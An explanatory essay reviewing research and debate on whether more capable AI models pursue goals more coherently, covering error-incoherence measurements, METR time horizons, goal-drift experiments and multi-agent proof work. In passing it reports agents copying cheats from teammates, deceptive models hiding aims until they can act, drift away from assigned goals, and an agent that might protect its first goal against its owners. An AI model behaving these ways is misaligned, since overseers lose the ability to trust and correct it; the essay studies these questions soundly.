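Stated preferences tend to be more consistent in more capable language models, but they are only one kind of evidence about coherence. Researchers have also asked experts how coherent they judge smarter systems to be, checked whether a model's mistakes repeat across attempts, and tested whether it can keep to one goal through long tasks.

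### A survey of animals, people, organizations and models

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked 14 scientists he knew to help test his hot mess theory, which holds that smarter entities behave less coherently. Most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a different six ranked them by coherence. One person both listed and ranked entities. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them what he expected to find.

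Within each category, the higher one group ranked an entity's intelligence, the lower the other group tended to rank its coherence. AI models also ranked far lower in coherence than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. This may be because the coherence question combined three things: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat scores higher than Google on the first two because it does only one thing. Someone with a dozen compatible hobbies might also score badly on the first two, and only the third distinguishes that person from the woman who sets her alarm and then silences it.

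Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that raters may have mistaken complexity for incoherence. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand less of what crows do. The raters were also few and had similar backgrounds, and he called the survey a pilot. The survey is better evidence of how experts perceive intelligent systems than of how those systems work.

Even if the raters were right, a less coherent agent could be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it scores 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% scores 30. One reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that the theory is reassuring only if a stronger agent has to be more coherent than a weaker one to harm it.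 But people harm many animals that the raters would probably have called more coherent than people.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) replaced the raters' impressions with a measurement of whether a model fails in the same way each time. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal should keep making the same mistake, whereas a hot mess should fail differently on each attempt.

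They had each model answer each question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. An archer whose arrows all land a metre to the left has a large bias and little variance. An archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the bullseye has the reverse. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

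error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For a set of questions, the team divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. A score of 0 means that every mistake is consistent, and a score of 1 means that all mistakes come from variation between attempts.

The measure behaves oddly on a task that a model can only pass or fail. Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and suppose the model passes with probability p. Its average score is p, so its bias is 1 − p. Its variance is p(1 − p), and the two parts add up to

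(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

which is just the failure rate. Dividing the variance by this leaves p, so the error-incoherence equals the success rate.

| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A model that improves from 10% to 90% on such a task therefore looks nine times as incoherent, although its answers vary exactly as much as before. If the woman with the alarm means to run every morning and manages it one morning in ten, her error-incoherence is only 0.1, because she nearly always fails in the same way. The measure doesn't detect internal conflict, and a conflict that the same side always wins counts as consistency.

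It does carry more information when there are several tasks or several possible answers. Suppose two models each pass half of their attempts on a pair of tasks. One always passes the first task and always fails the second, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes each task half the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. On a question with four options, a model that is right a quarter of the time scores 0.5 if it spreads its wrong answers evenly and 0.25 if it always gives the same wrong one. (These figures use the squared-error version of the measure. The team's main version for multiple-choice questions uses a different distance between answers, but they report that the versions gave similar results.)

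### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, answered questions about AI safety, and wrote fixes for bugs in real software. Automated tests checked the fixes.

When the researchers grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. It also rose with the number of actions a model took while fixing software. For the Qwen3 models, the rise was almost identical at every size, although the larger models got more answers right.

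The pass/fail formula can't explain this result, because models do worse on the questions they reason about longest, and on any one task a lower success rate means a lower error-incoherence. The explanation must be the mix of questions. Suppose a model always answers 19 of 20 easy questions correctly and always gets the other one wrong, but answers each of 20 hard questions correctly half the time. Its error-incoherence is 0 on the easy set and 0.5 on the hard one. So the finding suggests that a larger share of the errors on easy questions comes from a few questions the model consistently gets wrong, while errors on hard questions are more often on ones it sometimes answers correctly.

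Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Wrong answer keys could account for part of the trend on easy questions, because the researchers assume that every listed answer is correct. If a few easy questions have the wrong answer listed, a model that otherwise makes no mistakes will be marked wrong on those few every time, and its errors will look perfectly consistent.

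Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks did this better, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

This kind of variation is often easy to reduce. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. In the last row of the table, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. But averaging can't correct an irreversible action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

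### The critics and Sohl-Dickstein's replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the pseudonymous writer RobertM objected mainly to the word "incoherence". He imagined a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. Under the paper's formula, this model counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, even though it hardly ever makes an error and nothing prevents it from pursuing its goals steadily. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. Another critic added that variation can be the best policy. A good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, and the formula would treat that skill as noise.

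One of the paper's authors accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The author distinguished this measure from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single attempt are related, either of which could matter more for safety.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that he would still rather face the model in RobertM's example, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would probably differ between copies of the model and over time. RobertM also complained that the paper leaves out deceptive models, which behave well until they have a chance to act on their real aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that deception would appear as bias, since such a model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. That is right if the test includes situations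 where the model acts on its hidden aim. On a science quiz, the model would give honest answers, and nobody could learn about the aim from its errors.

They also disagreed about the effect of model size. RobertM pointed to the paper's results for Google's Gemma 3 models, whose error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three comparisons showed smarter systems making less consistent errors. He said he was claiming only that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent. But one of those two comparisons is the 2023 survey, whose raters judged something quite different from variation between attempts. The evidence from language models alone is mixed, which supports his modest claim but not the theory that smarter systems are messier.

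Several readers thought that difficulty might explain the result on reasoning length. Hard questions produce both longer reasoning and more slips, and nobody would expect a hard chemistry question to give a model more wrong goals. The team had partly addressed this by comparing a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were correct about as often. One critic replied that a short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support any. If so, the pattern would come from the questions, not from any tendency of the model.

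Another critic argued that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information and weigh it badly. Researchers could separate these by repeating the important facts just before the decision and giving the agent an easy way to ask for more. Failures that survived both changes would be the most likely to reflect a fault in the model's goals. The first two kinds resemble forgetfulness or lack of information more than internal conflict.

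More broadly, Sohl-Dickstein argues that trends measured in small systems have often held in much larger ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. RobertM objected that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, but said that the companies train to reduce the total error rather than either of its parts specifically, so the remaining errors could be of either kind.

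Hägele and colleagues write that consistent errors can predominate if developers reward the wrong thing, because a better model will then achieve the wrong thing more reliably. They therefore conclude that people should worry relatively more about badly chosen rewards, and relatively less about a model that coherently pursues a goal nobody trained into it.

### Do long tasks demand coherence?

1a3orn argued from human lives that becoming capable and becoming coherent take different kinds of work. A commenter replied that tasks, rather than minds, require coherence. A complicated task takes many actions, perhaps in several fields and over a long time, and they all have to serve the same end. Whatever completes the task must therefore behave much like an agent pursuing that end, at least until it finishes. On this view, companies are bound to produce this kind of coherence because they want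 AI that can do longer tasks.

Simple arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruins the work. The agent will finish 37% of the time. If the task takes 1,000 steps, it will finish about once in 23,000 attempts. To finish the longer task half the time, the agent would have to cut the chance of a ruinous mistake to about 0.07% per step, either by making fewer mistakes or by catching them before they do damage.

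METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes the best-known measurements of persistence on long tasks. It times people on tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to estimate each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model can complete half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, though the plausible range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it.

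In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

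The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

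Time horizons measure persistence only indirectly, because they are based on how long tasks take humans. A model that already knows what a programmer would spend three days looking up may need far fewer steps. Still, a model that kept changing what it was trying to do probably couldn't finish tasks this long, so the measurements support the commenter.

METR's results are also compatible with the error study, because METR measures how often a model succeeds, while Hägele and colleagues studied what the remaining failures look like. Suppose a model goes from never completing a certain week-long task to completing it half the time. It has become much better at persisting, but its error-incoherence on the task has risen from 0 to 0.5.

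Progress has been weaker on tasks that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may reflect poor judgment more than poor persistence, since a model can work steadily on a bad idea.

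### Holding on to an assigned goal

Experiments on goal drift test persistence more directly. An agent drifts when it gradually moves away from the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues had language models manage a simulated share portfolio over very long conversations. They told the agent, for example, to maximize profit, while news and messages from interested parties urged it to reduce emissions. Every model drifted more in settings that combined long work with such pressure. They also found evidence that the models increasingly continued patterns in the earlier text as the conversation grew.

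Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that serve the goal − money in shares that oppose it) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in profitable shares and 20% in green ones would score 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps of pressure, but drift stayed at or very near zero in every newer model tested.

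The newer models did much worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted from its goal. The team let GPT-4o-mini run the portfolio for 30 steps and then gave the whole history to another model. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without written reasoning mostly kept drifting. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it.

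In a related test, the agent had instructions to reduce emissions for a while and then return to maximizing profit. After a handover, many models followed the current goal when investing new money, putting it into profitable shares, but never sold the green shares they had bought under the old goal. People do the same when they take up a new plan but keep spending money on the old one.

These results are also some evidence against models having a single drive to follow instructions. With such a drive, the models that best obey the main instruction over a conflicting user message should also drift least, but Menon and colleagues found that obedience and resistance to drift were poorly related. Qwen3-235B came third at obeying the main instruction, behind the two GPT-5 models, but readily adopted another agent's drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user instead, yet resisted drift better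 in several tests. The text of a long conversation can evidently influence a model in ways that its ranking of instructions doesn't explain.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Teams of AI agents now carry out the longest AI projects. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents took 88 hours, or about 100 years of combined work if all of them ran throughout, and produced a proof that a computer checked.

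The team as a whole kept to one goal. It was a composite agent, meaning a group whose members together act like one agent. But its success doesn't show that each member was coherent, because a team can be far more reliable than the agents in it. Suppose each agent fails at a hard step in a proof 99.9% of the time, and the agents fail independently. If 10,000 of them try it, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 22,000. A proof checker can then pick out a successful attempt, and the thousands of failures only use up computing time.

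A long task requires coherence from the whole process, but much of it can come from outside the model, for example from a proof checker, automated tests or a fixed statement of the problem. After seeing the argument that tasks require coherence, 1a3orn largely accepted it for processes but still doubted it for minds. This outside help may also partly explain why models do best on work that a computer can check. When nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one, a team can't discard its failures. Actions in the outside world may also be impossible to undo.

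Agents working in a team can also lose the goal in new ways. Vaid's agents copied cheats from their teammates. In Menon and colleagues' handovers, which resemble one agent continuing another's work, models received the full history and many inherited the drift. But in Vaid's experiments, a fresh agent that received only the first agent's notes cheated little more than usual. If the difference in what the agents received explains the difference in results, developers could make a team more coherent by limiting what its members see of each other's work.

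Human organizations suggest that a composite agent can persist without being unified. A car company can produce cars for a century while its sales and engineering departments disagree about every model. Agents working on a single theorem have less to disagree about because they share an assignment. Sohl-Dickstein thinks people may form organizations with a mission partly to become more coherent than they are alone, but his raters judged the smarter organizations less coherent than the simpler ones.

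### Persistence without a fixed utility function

An agent can pursue an assigned task very persistently without having a fixed utility function over states of the world. A barrister may argue single-mindedly for a landlord on Monday and for a tenant on Tuesday. Someone who watched only one trial could describe the barrister as maximizing that client's chances, but no single ranking of verdicts would fit the barrister's conduct on both days.

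Menon and colleagues ran a test much like this. After an agent had maximized profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its original instructions to make lower emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, including GPT-5.1, the most persistent model in the study. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, possibly because they failed to detect the change. So the models that looked most like maximizers of one fixed function over portfolios were the ones that failed the test.

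Even if the GPT models have a fixed goal of doing whatever their instructions require, a drive to obey falls short of strong coherence. 1a3orn also observes that models don't try to get more tasks, persuade users to assign them, or steer themselves into situations where tasks are plentiful, all of which an agent that valued completing tasks for its own sake would do. A researcher who had tested two models disagreed, because following instructions and being confused didn't fully explain their behavior in his experiments. He concluded that they had some preferences that extended beyond the current task.

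Finishing a task also doesn't show that an agent has no conflicts left, only that none was bad enough to stop the work. An agent with more ability than the task needs can tolerate some waste, just as a busy person may leave a drawer messy because sorting it would take longer than occasionally hunting for the scissors.

The argument from tasks is stronger for longer tasks. An agent that spent ten years running a company would make almost all its choices within one assignment, and a single utility function might describe nearly everything it did. But owners change their plans, and they would want an agent that adopted the new plans, not one with a reason to protect its first goal.
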